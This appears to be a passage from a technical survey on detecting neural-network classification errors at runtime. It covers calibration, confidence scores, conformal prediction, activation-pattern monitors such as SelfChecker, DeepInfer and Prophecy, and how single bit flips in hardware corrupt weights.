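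Kalita and Singh found a related problem with scans of the retina. When they altered the scans slightly, many of the wrong answers stayed the same, so the average consistency score was well above the accuracy. Correcting for the different class proportions in the official training and test sets removed about 40% of the gap.

### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of correct answers. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if 80% of its outputs with a confidence of 0.8 are correct, and likewise for every other value. Calibration is a property of many outputs together, so a single wrong answer at 0.84 does not show that a classifier is poorly calibrated. About one in six answers at that confidence should be wrong.

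The usual measure is the expected calibration error. One sorts the outputs into bins by confidence, for example ten bins of equal width, and compares the accuracy in each bin with the average confidence there:

ECE = Σ_b (*n*_b / *N*) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here *n*_b is the number of outputs in bin *b* and *N* is the total number of outputs. Suppose 800 of 1,000 outputs have an average confidence of 0.95 and are right 90% of the time, while the other 200 have an average confidence of 0.60 and are right 70% of the time. The calibration error is then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06. This figure doesn't show that the first group is overconfident and the second underconfident.

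It is also hard to base a decision on an expected calibration error. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) ask what guarantee a practitioner could derive from a value of 0.11 on ordinary test data. There is no obvious answer, because the practitioner cannot tell from that value which outputs to reject.

### Why good calibration does not make a good alarm

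Suppose that two classifiers give identical answers to the same 1,000 images and get 900 right. They differ only in their confidence values.

| Classifier | Confidence | Outputs | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1,000 | 900 |
| B | 1.0 | 800 | 800 |
| B | 0.5 | 200 | 100 |

Both are perfectly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0. But A's confidence is useless as an alarm, because any threshold accepts or rejects all 1,000 outputs together. Its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing. With B, rejecting the 200 outputs at 0.5 removes every error but also rejects 100 correct outputs. Its AUROC is 0.94.

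For one of those 200 images, A gives a 10% chance of error and B gives 50%. Both figures are correct, because A's is the error rate among all the images and B's is the error rate among the difficult ones. The chance of error therefore depends on which group the image is counted in, and confidence values can be calibrated even if that group is not useful.

Confidence values can also separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly and still be poor probabilities. Suppose that a third classifier gives 0.99 whenever it is right and 0.98 whenever it is wrong. A threshold of 0.985 would catch every error with no false alarms, so the AUROC is 1. But 0.98 is far too high as a probability of being correct, because none of the answers that receive it are correct. The expected calibration error is 0.107 if the two values fall in separate bins and 0.089 if they share one, so it depends partly on the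 choice of bins. The maximum logit can also rank errors, although it need not lie between 0 and 1.

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that ranking and calibration are independent requirements, and that a system that only accepts or rejects outputs needs only the ranking. Its designers can set the threshold on labelled data, for example so that it rejects 20% of cases, without interpreting the confidence values. Calibration is needed when somebody does interpret them, such as a doctor who reads "80%" on a screen or an engineer who applies Chow's rule, which compares the probability of error with the penalty for a rejection.

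Engineers can often repair calibration after training. Temperature scaling does this for softmax values. Platt scaling does it for scores on other scales by fitting an S-shaped curve from the score to the observed frequency of correct answers. Jaeger and colleagues used Platt scaling on several such scores, and some of the scores were then about as well calibrated as softmax confidence. No such repair would help classifier A, because its outputs all have the same value and a curve that converts one value into another can't separate them.

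### Confidence far from the training data

Good calibration on test images is little evidence of good calibration on images of a different kind. Hein and colleagues proved that, for a large class of networks, confidence rises towards 1 as inputs move far from the training data.

Their result concerns ReLU networks, whose units replace negative totals with zero. As long as the same units stay above zero, such a network only multiplies and adds, so each logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The weights change when a unit switches on or off, which divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions. A straight line outwards from the origin, where every input is zero, eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the differences between the logits grow in proportion to the distance from the origin, apart from constants that matter less and less.

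With two classes, a logit gap of 2 gives a confidence of 1 / (1 + *e*⁻²), or 0.88. If the gap scales with the input, multiplying the input by five raises the gap to 10 and the confidence to 0.99995. Scaling the input does not make the answer more likely to be right. The theorem covers almost every direction and requires only that no region gives two answers identical weights. A normally trained network would hardly ever have such a region.

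Temperature scaling doesn't prevent this. With *T* = 2, the gap of 10 becomes 5 and the confidence drops to 0.993, but at twice the distance it returns to 0.99995. Rejecting low-confidence outputs doesn't help either, since these outputs have high confidence. Hein and colleagues conclude that no technique working on the classifier's output can identify such inputs. Their conclusion may be too strong for scores other than softmax confidence, because the gap can also widen while both logits fall. If the logits go from −1 and −3 to −5 and −15, the confidence rises, but the maximum logit drops from −1 to −5, which a monitor could flag.

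Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range and an image cannot move outwards indefinitely. It still explains why one shouldn't expect confidence to fall on strange inputs, and the digit classifier that gave random noise an average confidence of 91% shows the same behaviour within that range. Not all networks behave this way. In a radial basis function network, each unit responds only to inputs close to a stored training example, and Hein and colleagues show that the proportions become almost equal far from all the examples.

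Their remedy for ReLU networks is to fill half of each training batch with noise images, for which the network must learn to give every class the same confidence. Before each training step, a search alters the pixels of each noise image, by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, to find the version with the highest confidence, and the network trains on that version. This lowered confidence on noise and on pictures from unrelated tasks, while accuracy on the original task stayed similar. Engineers who have to monitor a finished network cannot use this method, because it requires retraining.

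High confidence on an unfamiliar input can be justified. In *Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments*, Sahu, Vállez and colleagues (2020) trained a network to recognise diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and recorded which units in a late layer were active for each training image. A few new images produced patterns that had never occurred in training, and the network classified all of them with a confidence of at least 92%. Sahu and colleagues see this as a limitation of confidence scores, but the high confidence was appropriate if the answers were right. They do not report that the answers were wrong, and each answer matched the label of the most similar training pattern.

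### Which scores find the most errors

Until recently, experiments on how well confidence ranks errors under realistic conditions were hard to compare. Separate groups of researchers studied wrong answers on ordinary images, unfamiliar images, and selective classification. They used different tests and rarely included one another's methods. Jaeger and colleagues tested methods from all three fields in the same way.

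They distinguished several sources of failure. The simplest is a wrong answer on an image like those in training. Under a covariate shift, the image looks different but its true class is still among the possible answers. Noise, blur, a new hospital's scanner or a dog breed missing from the training set can all cause this. Under a new-class shift, the true class is not among the possible answers.

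The tests used six image collections: house numbers, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, photographs from wildlife cameras, microscope slides of tissue, and BREEDS, a set built from ImageNet to test unseen varieties of known classes. Jaeger and colleagues ran most methods on both a convolutional network and a vision transformer pre-trained on a large collection of photographs.

Their measure was the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the error rate among accepted outputs, averaged over all acceptance rates from 0 to 100%. Lower is better. For the two classifiers with 900 correct answers out of 1,000, it is 10% for A and about 1% for B. Unlike the AUROC, it also improves when the network makes fewer errors overall, which matters because some methods alter the network. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet, the second network trained to estimate the true-class probability, had a better AUROC than softmax outputs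 averaged over dropout runs. But dropout had also made the classifier more accurate, and the area under the risk-coverage curve was 6.7% with dropout and 7.3% with ConfidNet.

The table gives some of the results for the vision transformer. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a hidden layer's activations are from those typical of training images, relative to their usual spread.

| Test images | Softmax confidence | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis distance |
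|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 1.4% | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 6.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-100, unseen varieties | 7.0% | 8.6% | 15.8% |
| Wildlife cameras, ordinary | 8.6% | 11.1% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-100 with CIFAR-10 classes added | 23.8% | 22.6% | 21.9% |
| CIFAR-100 with TinyImageNet classes added | 25.5% | 25.3% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100 with house numbers added | 45.6% | 45.2% | 47.0% |

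The figures in the last three rows are high because every image from a new class counts as an error. The scores built for unfamiliar inputs had an advantage only in those rows, and the Mahalanobis distance lost that advantage when the new images were house numbers. Across the whole study, softmax confidence, from one run or averaged over 50 dropout runs, was best or close to best on ordinary images and on every shift except new classes. Jaeger and colleagues concluded that no published method they tested beats softmax confidence across a realistic range of failures.

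Softmax confidence did not do best in every comparison. With the convolutional network, ConfidNet halved the average error rate on tissue slides, from 1.0% to 0.5%, but more than doubled the rate on wildlife photographs, from 6.2% to 14.3%. The tissue result alone would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing a method for the wildlife photographs.

The study also found that rounding had made softmax confidence look worse than it is. Computers usually store these values in 32 bits, which rounds a number to 1 if it is less than about 0.00000003 below 1. Once the top logit exceeds the others by about 17, the confidence is stored as exactly 1, so all such outputs tie. On CIFAR-10 this happened to 82% of the vision transformer's outputs. Computing the softmax in 64 bits raised the AUROC from 0.859 to 0.949 without any change to the network. Earlier comparisons that used the default precision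 may therefore have underrated softmax confidence, especially for very accurate networks.

### Unfamiliar inputs and actual errors

The survey by Ferreira and colleagues gives similar evidence about methods that modify the softmax output or replace it with another score from the logits, such as the energy score. These methods need little computation and have shown promise in detecting new classes, shifted images and deliberate attacks. However, the survey reports that their performance "appears to drop" when the task is to detect the model's actual errors. This finding is tentative, because the survey also reports that experiments in the field have conflicting results and use different evaluation methods.

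An example suggests why the drop occurs. Suppose one ordinary image produces logits of 14 for pedestrian and 13 for cyclist, and another produces 9 and 4. The first image is full of detail but could show either, so its confidence is only 0.73, while the second has a confidence of 0.99. The first image ranks as safer by maximum logit, because 14 is more than 9. That ranking may be sensible for judging whether an image resembles the training data, but the first answer is more likely to be wrong.

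Ferreira and colleagues also warn that engineers cannot use unmodified output scores to detect failures, because a network can be wrong with high confidence. The results of Jaeger and colleagues are consistent with this, though they compared scores with one another and not with the needs of a safety-critical system. With the convolutional network, softmax confidence did better than most other scores on wildlife photographs, but the average error rate among accepted outputs was still 6.2%.

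More recent experiments have mostly confirmed the ranking. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) compared 20 detectors on five networks trained on ImageNet. Each network was tested on 77 sets of shifted images, which included 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths, photographs chosen for being hard to classify, and drawings and other renditions. On a vision transformer, softmax confidence had an average AUROC of 0.854, against 0.802 for the maximum logit and 0.774 for the energy score. The Mahalanobis distance scored below chance, at 0.423, so wrong answers tended to look more typical than correct ones. On another network, ConvNeXt, it scored 0.807, still below softmax confidence at 0.853.

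These results are striking because all the test images were shifted, which is the condition many of the losing detectors were designed for. Shin and Kim seem unlikely to have been biased in favour of plain softmax confidence, because its strength made the improvement from their own method look smaller.

Their method combines softmax confidence with a distance computed from hidden activations. By AUROC, the combination was at least as good as confidence alone in 379 of 385 comparisons, but the gain was often tiny. The average AUROC rose from 0.8537 to 0.8545 on the vision transformer, and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 on EfficientNet, the network where softmax confidence had been weakest. Neither the confidence nor the distance will reveal an error if a shifted image looks entirely typical of the wrong class.

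Shin and Kim attribute the small gains to redundancy: confidence already captures most of what a distance can measure. Measuring the distance to the predicted class instead of the whole training set improved the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points when the distance was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with softmax confidence. Gogulapati had found that adding a distance to confidence made detection worse on CIFAR-10, and had listed this kind of redundancy as a possible reason without testing it.

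Softmax confidence is not the best score on every dataset. On CIFAR-100, Shin and Kim found that a score based on the distance to the boundary between classes had an average AUROC of 0.801, against 0.792 for softmax confidence. On ImageNet, the same score was worse than softmax confidence in most comparisons, by up to 0.066. Kalita and Singh cite a benchmark of medical images under distribution shift in which no score was consistently the best. Softmax confidence is therefore a sensible default, but engineers have to compare it with alternatives on data from their own application.

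When the inputs change, a confidence value can still rank outputs usefully while the error rate at a fixed threshold rises well above what the designers intended. Jaeger and colleagues set thresholds for ConfidNet on CIFAR-100 with the procedure of Geifman and El-Yaniv, aiming to guarantee an error rate of at most 15% among accepted outputs. On ordinary test images, the error rate exceeded this target by a negligible amount at most. On corrupted images, the guarantee began to fail.

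### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction provides a guarantee with an exact probability that doesn't depend on the network being calibrated. It does so by changing the output from a single answer to a set of answers. A common version works as follows:

1. Run the finished network on *n* labelled images that played no part in training. For each image, compute 1 minus the proportion given to the true answer, so that a high value means a poor prediction.
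2. Choose β, the acceptable probability that the set will miss the true answer.
3. Sort the *n* values and take the *m*-th smallest, where *m* is (*n* + 1)(1 − β) rounded up. Call this value *t*.
4. For a new image, output every answer whose proportion is at least 1 − *t*.

The set then contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − β. With 99 labelled images and β = 0.1, *m* is 90. If the 90th smallest value is 0.9, the set includes every answer with a proportion of at least 0.1. For the image with proportions of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, the set would be "pedestrian or cyclist".

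The proof assumes that the labelled images and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they might have arrived is equally likely. The new image's value is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the values. The set misses the true answer only if the new value is larger than the 90th smallest of the others, which requires a rank of 91 or more. Ten of the 100 ranks qualify, so the probability of a miss is at most 10% (ties cannot increase it). The proof doesn't depend on how good the network is, so a poor network satisfies the guarantee too, but with larger sets.

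The guarantee is an average over all images, so it doesn't give the chance of error for a particular image. Suppose that 90% of images are easy and 10% are difficult, and that the sets always contain the true answer for the easy images and never for the difficult ones. The sets then contain the true answer 90% of the time, which meets the guarantee, but they fail on every difficult image. Classifier A has the same problem.

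The guarantee doesn't cover the accepted outputs alone when an engineer accepts only sets with one answer and treats sets with several answers as alarms. If half of all images get a single answer, and all the misses fall in that half, one in five accepted outputs is wrong even though the overall miss rate is 10%.

The probability is also an average over the samples of labelled images one might have drawn. For a particular sample of 99 images, the true rate of misses could easily be 7% or 13% instead of 10%. Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound, by contrast, is meant to hold for nearly every sample.

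Kalita and Singh use the same reasoning for a different guarantee, that small changes to an image will not alter the answer. On a set of calibration images, they measure how far the six changes from their consistency test move the logits. They multiply each image's largest movement by √2 to get the largest logit margin that the changes could have overcome. The *m*-th smallest product is the threshold, and the system certifies a new image if its logit margin is larger. The probability that the system certifies an image and one of the changes still alters the answer is at most β, and this bound held in all 84 runs.

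This certificate needs no labels, so it can't show whether an answer is correct. A cyclist whom the network firmly classifies as a pedestrian may well receive a certificate. The bound is also a fraction of all images, not of the certified ones, so if β is 5% and only 10% of images receive certificates, up to half of the certified answers could change.

Both methods depend on exchangeability, so their guarantees, like the bounds on the error rate, no longer hold when the inputs change. Neither method detects this. Once someone has noticed the change, new calibration images can restore the guarantees.

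Calibrating on a single group, such as people in wheelchairs, can also give a guarantee within that group. The monitor must then be able to identify which images belong to the group. The rule for *m* requires at least 9 labelled images from the group for β = 10%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer, *m* is larger than *n*, and the only set that satisfies the guarantee is the one containing every possible answer.

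## Error signals computed from hidden layers

Most of the scores described so far are computed from the logits. The hidden layers before them produce hundreds or thousands of activations for the same input, and the logits keep only part of that detail. For most monitors that use hidden layers, engineers first run the trained network on known data and record its activations. In operation, the monitor raises an alarm when an input produces activations unlike the recorded ones.

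Such an alarm shows only that the activations are unusual. Experiments have to establish how often unusual activations accompany a wrong answer.

### On/off patterns

The simplest record is a list of which units are on. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, built a monitor of this kind for a ReLU layer close to the output:

1. After training, run the training images through the network again and keep those it classifies correctly.
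2. For each of these images, write 1 for every unit with an activation above zero and 0 for every other unit. Store the resulting pattern under the image's class.
3. In operation, compute the pattern for the new image and compare it with the patterns stored for the class that the network has just predicted. The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of positions in which they differ.
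4. Raise an alarm if the distance to every stored pattern exceeds a chosen limit.

Suppose the layer has six units, and the stored patterns for "pedestrian" are 110100, 110110 and 100100. The network classifies a new image as a pedestrian, and the activations are 0.7, 0, 0, 1.9, 0.4 and 0, which give the pattern 100110. This pattern differs from the second and third stored patterns in one position each, and from the first in two. The monitor therefore raises an alarm if the limit is 0 but not if it is 1. An image with the pattern 001001 differs from every stored pattern in at least four positions and would set off the alarm at any limit up to 3.

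Cheng and colleagues store the patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact graph of yes/no questions. Checking a pattern takes time at most proportional to the number of units, however many patterns the diagram holds. In practice the diagrams can handle about 200 units, so in larger layers the monitor reads only the units that most influence the predicted class.

They tested the monitor on a digit classifier that got 1.19% of its validation images wrong, reading a layer of 40 units. If there were 10,000 images, the usual number for this dataset, the published percentages correspond to these counts:

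| Limit | Alarms | Errors caught | False alarms | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 684 | 37 |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 157 | 75 |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 41 | 100 |

A new pattern raises the chance that the answer is wrong from about 1% to 11% with a limit of 0, and to 32% with a limit of 2. Most alarms are still false at every limit, and although a higher limit makes them more reliable, it also misses more errors. Raising the limit from 0 to 2 reduces the share of errors detected from 69% to 16%. Even with a limit of 0, 37 of the 119 errors raised no alarm, because their patterns exactly matched those of correctly classified training images from the class the network wrongly chose.

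On traffic signs, where the monitor covered only stop signs, up to 54.5% of its alarms were real errors. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 240 images. That would mean six of 11 alarms were real errors, so the estimate is very rough.

Cheng and colleagues point out that any pattern the monitor fails to find is certain to be new, because it stores every pattern from the correctly classified training images. They argue that this certainty makes the monitor easier to certify than a statistical detector. However, a new pattern does not always mean a wrong answer, and the network's answer was correct in two thirds or more of the alarms on digits.

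### Intervals and distances

On/off patterns treat activations of 0.01 and 50 the same. An interval monitor records the smallest and largest activation of each unit on known data, adds a small margin, and raises an alarm if any unit's activation falls outside its range. This resembles the check that Myllyaho and colleagues proposed to their software architects. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) generalises both kinds of monitor by using two bits per unit, which can encode four ranges instead of two.

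The ranges ignore how units vary together. Suppose that two units both have activations of 1 for some training images and 5 for the others. An image that produces 1 in one unit and 5 in the other is unlike anything in the data, but both values lie within their ranges. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023), a tutorial on such monitors, describes a remedy in which engineers cluster the recorded activations and compute separate ranges for each cluster. The image with 1 and 5 would then fall outside the ranges of both clusters. Another weakness is that a single odd training image can permanently widen a range.

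Statistical monitors are less sensitive to single images because they measure an activation's distance from its average relative to its usual spread, the standard deviation. If the activations follow a bell curve, about 99.7% lie within three standard deviations of the average. But in a layer of 100 independent units, about 26% of ordinary images would have at least one activation outside that range, so some monitors allow a few violations before raising an alarm. The activations may also not follow a bell curve, in which case as many as 11% of a unit's activations can lie three or more standard deviations from the average. The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues recommends using this more cautious limit.

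The Mahalanobis distance takes the relations between units into account:

*D*² = (*h* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*)

where *h* is the list of activations for the new input, *μ* the list of averages, and Σ the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of units varies together. Take two units with averages of 0, standard deviations of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Activations of 2 and 2 are at a distance of about 2.1, while 2 and −2 are at a distance of about 8.9, although each unit alone is equally far from its average in both cases.

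The distance is well suited to finding unusual combinations of activations, but a network can give a wrong answer without one. In experiments by Jaeger and colleagues and by Shin and Kim, the distance was usually worse than softmax confidence at ranking errors.

### Whether the layers agree with the answer

SelfChecker determines which class the hidden-layer activations most resemble and compares that class with the network's answer. Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (*Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, 2021) took the idea from earlier work showing that a network can reach the correct answer in a middle layer and then change it to a wrong one.

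For each layer and each class, SelfChecker estimates how densely the training images of that class fill each part of the space of possible activations. It does this with kernel density estimation, which places a small bell curve on every recorded point and adds the curves up. For a single unit, the density at an activation *x* is

*f*(*x*) = (1 / *mh*) Σᵢ *K*((*x* − *x*ᵢ) / *h*)

where *x*₁ to *x*ₘ are the recorded activations, *K* is the bell curve and *h* sets its width. A new image is then assigned, in each layer, to the class with the highest density at its activations.

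In an example from the paper, a network with three convolutional layers misclassifies a handwritten 6 as a 1. The layers assign the image to 1, 6 and 6. Two of the three differ from the network's output, so SelfChecker raises an alarm and suggests 6 instead. For a correctly recognised 3, the layers give 3, 3 and 2, and SelfChecker raises no alarm.

Some layers are more informative than others, so for each predicted class, SelfChecker tests every combination of layers on validation images and keeps the one that detects errors best. It also uses a second set of layers to choose an alternative answer. If the alternative matches the network's answer, SelfChecker cancels the alarm.

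Xiao and colleagues compared SelfChecker with three other monitors on ten combinations of network and image dataset. The three were ConfidNet, a second network trained to estimate the true-class probability; Dissector, which trains additional classifiers on the hidden layers; and SelfOracle, which was designed for video from self-driving cars.

| Monitor | Detection rate | False alarm rate | F1 |
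|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 60.6% | 2.0% | 68.07% |
| ConfidNet | 54.3% | 4.0% | 59.30% |
| Dissector | 60.1% | 7.7% | 57.83% |
| SelfOracle | 10.7% | 5.3% | 10.25% |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are real errors. The paper describes SelfChecker's F1 as "8.77% higher" than ConfidNet's, but the difference is 8.77 percentage points, or about 15% in relative terms. The average covers only the image classifiers. On two driving networks, SelfChecker's F1 was 49.88% and 37.25%, slightly higher than SelfOracle's both times.

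The comparison leaves out plain softmax confidence. Xiao and colleagues dismiss it because 75% of one network's wrong answers on CIFAR-10 had a confidence above 70%. But Hendrycks and Gimpel showed that such high values can still separate wrong answers from correct ones. An indirect comparison favours SelfChecker. On a CIFAR-10 network with 80% accuracy, it caught 62% of errors with 2% false alarms. Judging from Weiss and Tonella's figures, softmax confidence caught a little over half of the errors with about 10% false alarms on a network of similar accuracy. The networks and settings differed, so only a direct test could show which method is better.

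### Conditions derived from the weights

*Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (Ahmed, Gao and Rajan, 2024) describes DeepInfer, which adapts a method from conventional programming. The method starts from a condition that a program's result should satisfy and works backwards through the program to the condition that the input must satisfy. DeepInfer treats the network as the program and uses its parameters in the strict sense, its weights and biases, to derive the input condition.

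Take a network with one input *x*, a weight of 2, a bias of 1 and a sigmoid output, 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ), where *z* is 2*x* + 1. The output is at least 0.95 if *z* is at least ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and therefore if *x* is at least 0.97. (The rule printed in the paper subtracts the bias after dividing by the weight. That would give 0.47, for which the output is only 0.87.)

The derivation is no longer exact when there are several inputs. For example, no separate limits on *x*₁ and *x*₂ are equivalent to requiring that *x*₁ + *x*₂ be at least 2.94. DeepInfer approximates this requirement with one limit per input, such as 1.47 for each. Inputs of 3 and 1 would then violate the second limit, although their sum is large enough.

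On validation data, DeepInfer counts how often each input feature violates its limit and uses the average count as a threshold. In operation, it flags the answer as wrong if more features are above the threshold than below it. This check uses only the input, so it needs neither the activations nor the logits. The conditions are derived from weights that are the same for every input, but inputs can differ in whether they satisfy them, so the result could in principle separate right answers from wrong ones.

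Whether it does depends on the starting condition. In the experiments, the output had to be at least 0.95. A diabetes classifier with one output meets this condition only when it gives a confident "yes", whether or not that answer is correct, so a correct "no" fails it too.

Ahmed and colleagues tested DeepInfer on 29 small networks for tabular data, such as records of bank customers and diabetes patients. They report a recall of 0.98 and an F1 of 0.84 on the more accurate networks, against 0.59 and 0.52 for SelfChecker. However, SelfChecker failed to run or gave degenerate results on many of these networks. In this paper, recall is the share of *correct* answers that the monitor accepts, so a monitor that accepted every answer would score 1. According to the published counts, DeepInfer accepted 184 of 185 wrong answers on the four diabetes networks. Its F1 of 0.87 on the first of these networks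 is no better than a monitor would get by never raising an alarm.

The paper also reports a correlation of 0.88 between violations and wrong answers. This seems to compare each network's totals across the 29 networks, since the published totals give nearly the same figure. The bank networks had 2,116 test cases with 28 features each, while the others had at most 292 cases and 22 features, so both totals are larger for the bank networks regardless of what the conditions measure. Among the 12 bank networks alone, the correlation is about −0.4.

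### Rules learned from activations

*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) introduced Prophecy, a method that learns rules from examples instead of deriving them from the weights. It runs the network on many inputs, records which units in a layer are on, and trains a decision tree to predict some property of the output from that record. Each path through the tree is a rule, such as "if unit 3 is on and unit 8 is off, the network outputs 'cyclist'". A separate program can then try to prove that the rule holds for every possible input. If it fails, the rule remains "likely", supported only by the recorded examples.

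Prophecy detects errors by training a decision tree to predict whether the network classified an example correctly. It does this for several layers and takes a majority vote. This method targets wrong answers directly rather than unusual ones, but like ConfidNet, Prophecy has few errors to learn from.

ICOS extends likely rules beyond activations. It checks likely invariants over the inputs, the training data and the network. These invariants are properties that correct classifications are expected to satisfy. As with Prophecy's likely rules, observed cases support an invariant but don't prove it, so a correct answer can violate it.

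### The 2024 replicability study

In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the results for SelfChecker and DeepInfer and compared both with Prophecy, which nobody had used to detect errors before. They used DeepInfer's 29 tabular networks, which cover bank marketing, German credit, house prices and diabetes, and the one image network published with SelfChecker's code, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 80% accuracy.

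The replication closely reproduced SelfChecker's result on that network, with an F1 of 72.63% against the original 72.69%. It reproduced DeepInfer's results only in part. The numbers of accepted and flagged answers matched for all eight house-price and diabetes networks and for six of the twelve bank networks, but not for the other 15 networks. For ten of the bank networks, the two papers report different counts of how many answers the network itself got right. For one credit network, DeepInfer accepted all 200 answers in the original paper but 111 in the replication. Pinconschi and colleagues traced the differences to scripts that varied from network to network, a missing branch in the code, and values read from a file instead of computed. They could not reliably reproduce DeepInfer's detection results.

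SelfChecker needed a different density estimate to run on tables, and DeepInfer needed its conditions derived for a hidden layer instead of the input to run on images. Prophecy ran on both types of data without changes and used about a tenth of SelfChecker's memory on the image network.

Pinconschi and colleagues ranked the tools by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely alarms agree with errors. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance and −1 for complete disagreement. On the tabular networks, DeepInfer averaged 0.41, SelfChecker 0.33 and Prophecy 0.31. On the image network, SelfChecker scored 0.69, DeepInfer 0.63 and Prophecy 0.06, though Prophecy reached 0.50 after training on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. They concluded that DeepInfer performed best on average.

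This ranking is doubtful, because the published counts don't add up. They credit DeepInfer with detecting 3,938 errors on the image network, which made only 1,955. The tables for DeepInfer and Prophecy appear to have exchanged true alarms and false alarms. Exchanging them back makes every row agree with the number of errors that the network made. The image results then become:

| Monitor | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Coefficient as published | Coefficient recomputed |
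|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 63.6% | 2.6% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Prophecy, balanced training | 72.8% | 18.8% | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| DeepInfer | 76.3% | 48.9% | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| Prophecy | 9.5% | 1.1% | 0.06 | 0.20 |

On the tabular networks, the same correction lowers DeepInfer's average from 0.41 to about −0.05, no better than chance, and Prophecy's from 0.31 to about 0.21. SelfChecker's tabular results can't be corrected this way because its rows are based on 538 errors for every bank network, although ten of the twelve made between 189 and 212. The study therefore supports SelfChecker on one image network and gives no usable ranking of all three tools on tabular data.

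The study did not compare against softmax confidence, and neither did the two papers it examined. Work on Prophecy has continued, and *Prophecy* (2025) reports a first investigation with vision-language models, which process images and text together.

### From "unusual" to "wrong"

A layer of 40 units has about a trillion possible patterns, and a training set of tens of thousands of images can contain only a tiny fraction of them. New patterns therefore often accompany correct answers in operation, as probably happened with the retina classifier of Sahu and colleagues.

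Errors can also occur with familiar activation patterns because the last layers compute the answer from the activations before them. If a cyclist produces activations typical of a pedestrian just before the output layer, the network will answer "pedestrian", and a monitor reading those activations will detect nothing unusual. Earlier layers are less closely tied to the answer, so they could reveal such an error, but their activations may also carry less information about the class. SelfChecker settles this trade-off by trial, searching for the best combination of layers.

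A proof can give an activation a meaning beyond correlation. The tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes how an interval monitor can provide part of such a proof. A verification program assumes that activations stay within the recorded ranges and analyses only the layers after them. It might prove, for example, that no activations within the ranges can produce a steering angle above 30 degrees. The steering limit is then certain to hold whenever the monitor raises no alarm, and an alarm means that the proof does not cover the input. But somebody has to write down the property to be proved, which is possible for a steering limit but not for "this is a pedestrian". Similarly, Prophecy can prove that the network answers "cyclist" for every input with a certain activation pattern, but not that all those inputs show a cyclist.

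Where no such property is available, experiments that change activations could provide evidence. If unusual values in certain units cause a group of errors, resetting those units to typical values should correct many of these errors, and do so more often than equally large changes to other units. The reset should also rarely make correct answers wrong.

SelfChecker's suggested answers allow a weaker test of the same kind. If hidden layers contained the right answer when the output was wrong, using the suggestions should noticeably improve accuracy. Accuracy rose only from 80.45% to 80.63% on the CIFAR-10 network, and fell by about 0.6 percentage points on two CIFAR-100 networks. The CIFAR-10 figures imply about 1,210 true alarms and 164 false ones. SelfChecker raises an alarm only if its suggestion differs from the network's answer, so each false alarm replaced a correct answer with a wrong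 one. Since the net gain was 18 correct answers, the suggestion was right for about 182 of the 1,210 detected errors, or 15%. Guessing among the other nine classes would have been right 11% of the time. For another CIFAR-10 network, the same calculation gives about a third. On these images, disagreement between the layers was a useful sign of error, but the disagreeing layers seldom had the right answer.

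## Activation ranges and weight checks for hardware faults

Hardware faults also produce unusual activations, and in this case engineers can trace how. If a charged particle flips a bit in a memory chip, the number format determines the new value, and the network's arithmetic determines how that value affects later layers. Researchers can also identify the resulting errors without labels by running the same image through an intact copy of the network and comparing the answers. Some count every changed answer as an error, while others use only images that the intact copy classifies correctly.

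### How one flipped bit changes an answer

Computers often store a weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. Apart from the sign, its value is

1.fraction × 2^(*E* − 127)

where *E* is the whole number that the exponent bits encode. The weight 0.5 is 1.0 × 2⁻¹, so *E* is 126, or 01111110 in binary. If the top exponent bit flips, *E* becomes 254 and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Most other flips do much less:

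| Flipped bit of 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |

A unit that multiplies the corrupted weight by an input of 1 gets a total of about 1.7 × 10³⁸, whatever its other inputs are. In the next layer, units with a positive weight for this value also get enormous activations, and ReLU sets those with a negative weight to zero. By the last layer, the logits depend on the corrupted value and hardly at all on the image. If the input is 0 instead, the product is 0 and the fault has no effect on that image. An input of 2 would push the total past the largest number the format can hold, and it would become infinity. Subtracting one infinity from another gives NaN, the code for "not a number". A weight between 1 and 2 can turn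 into infinity or NaN directly, as *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) points out.
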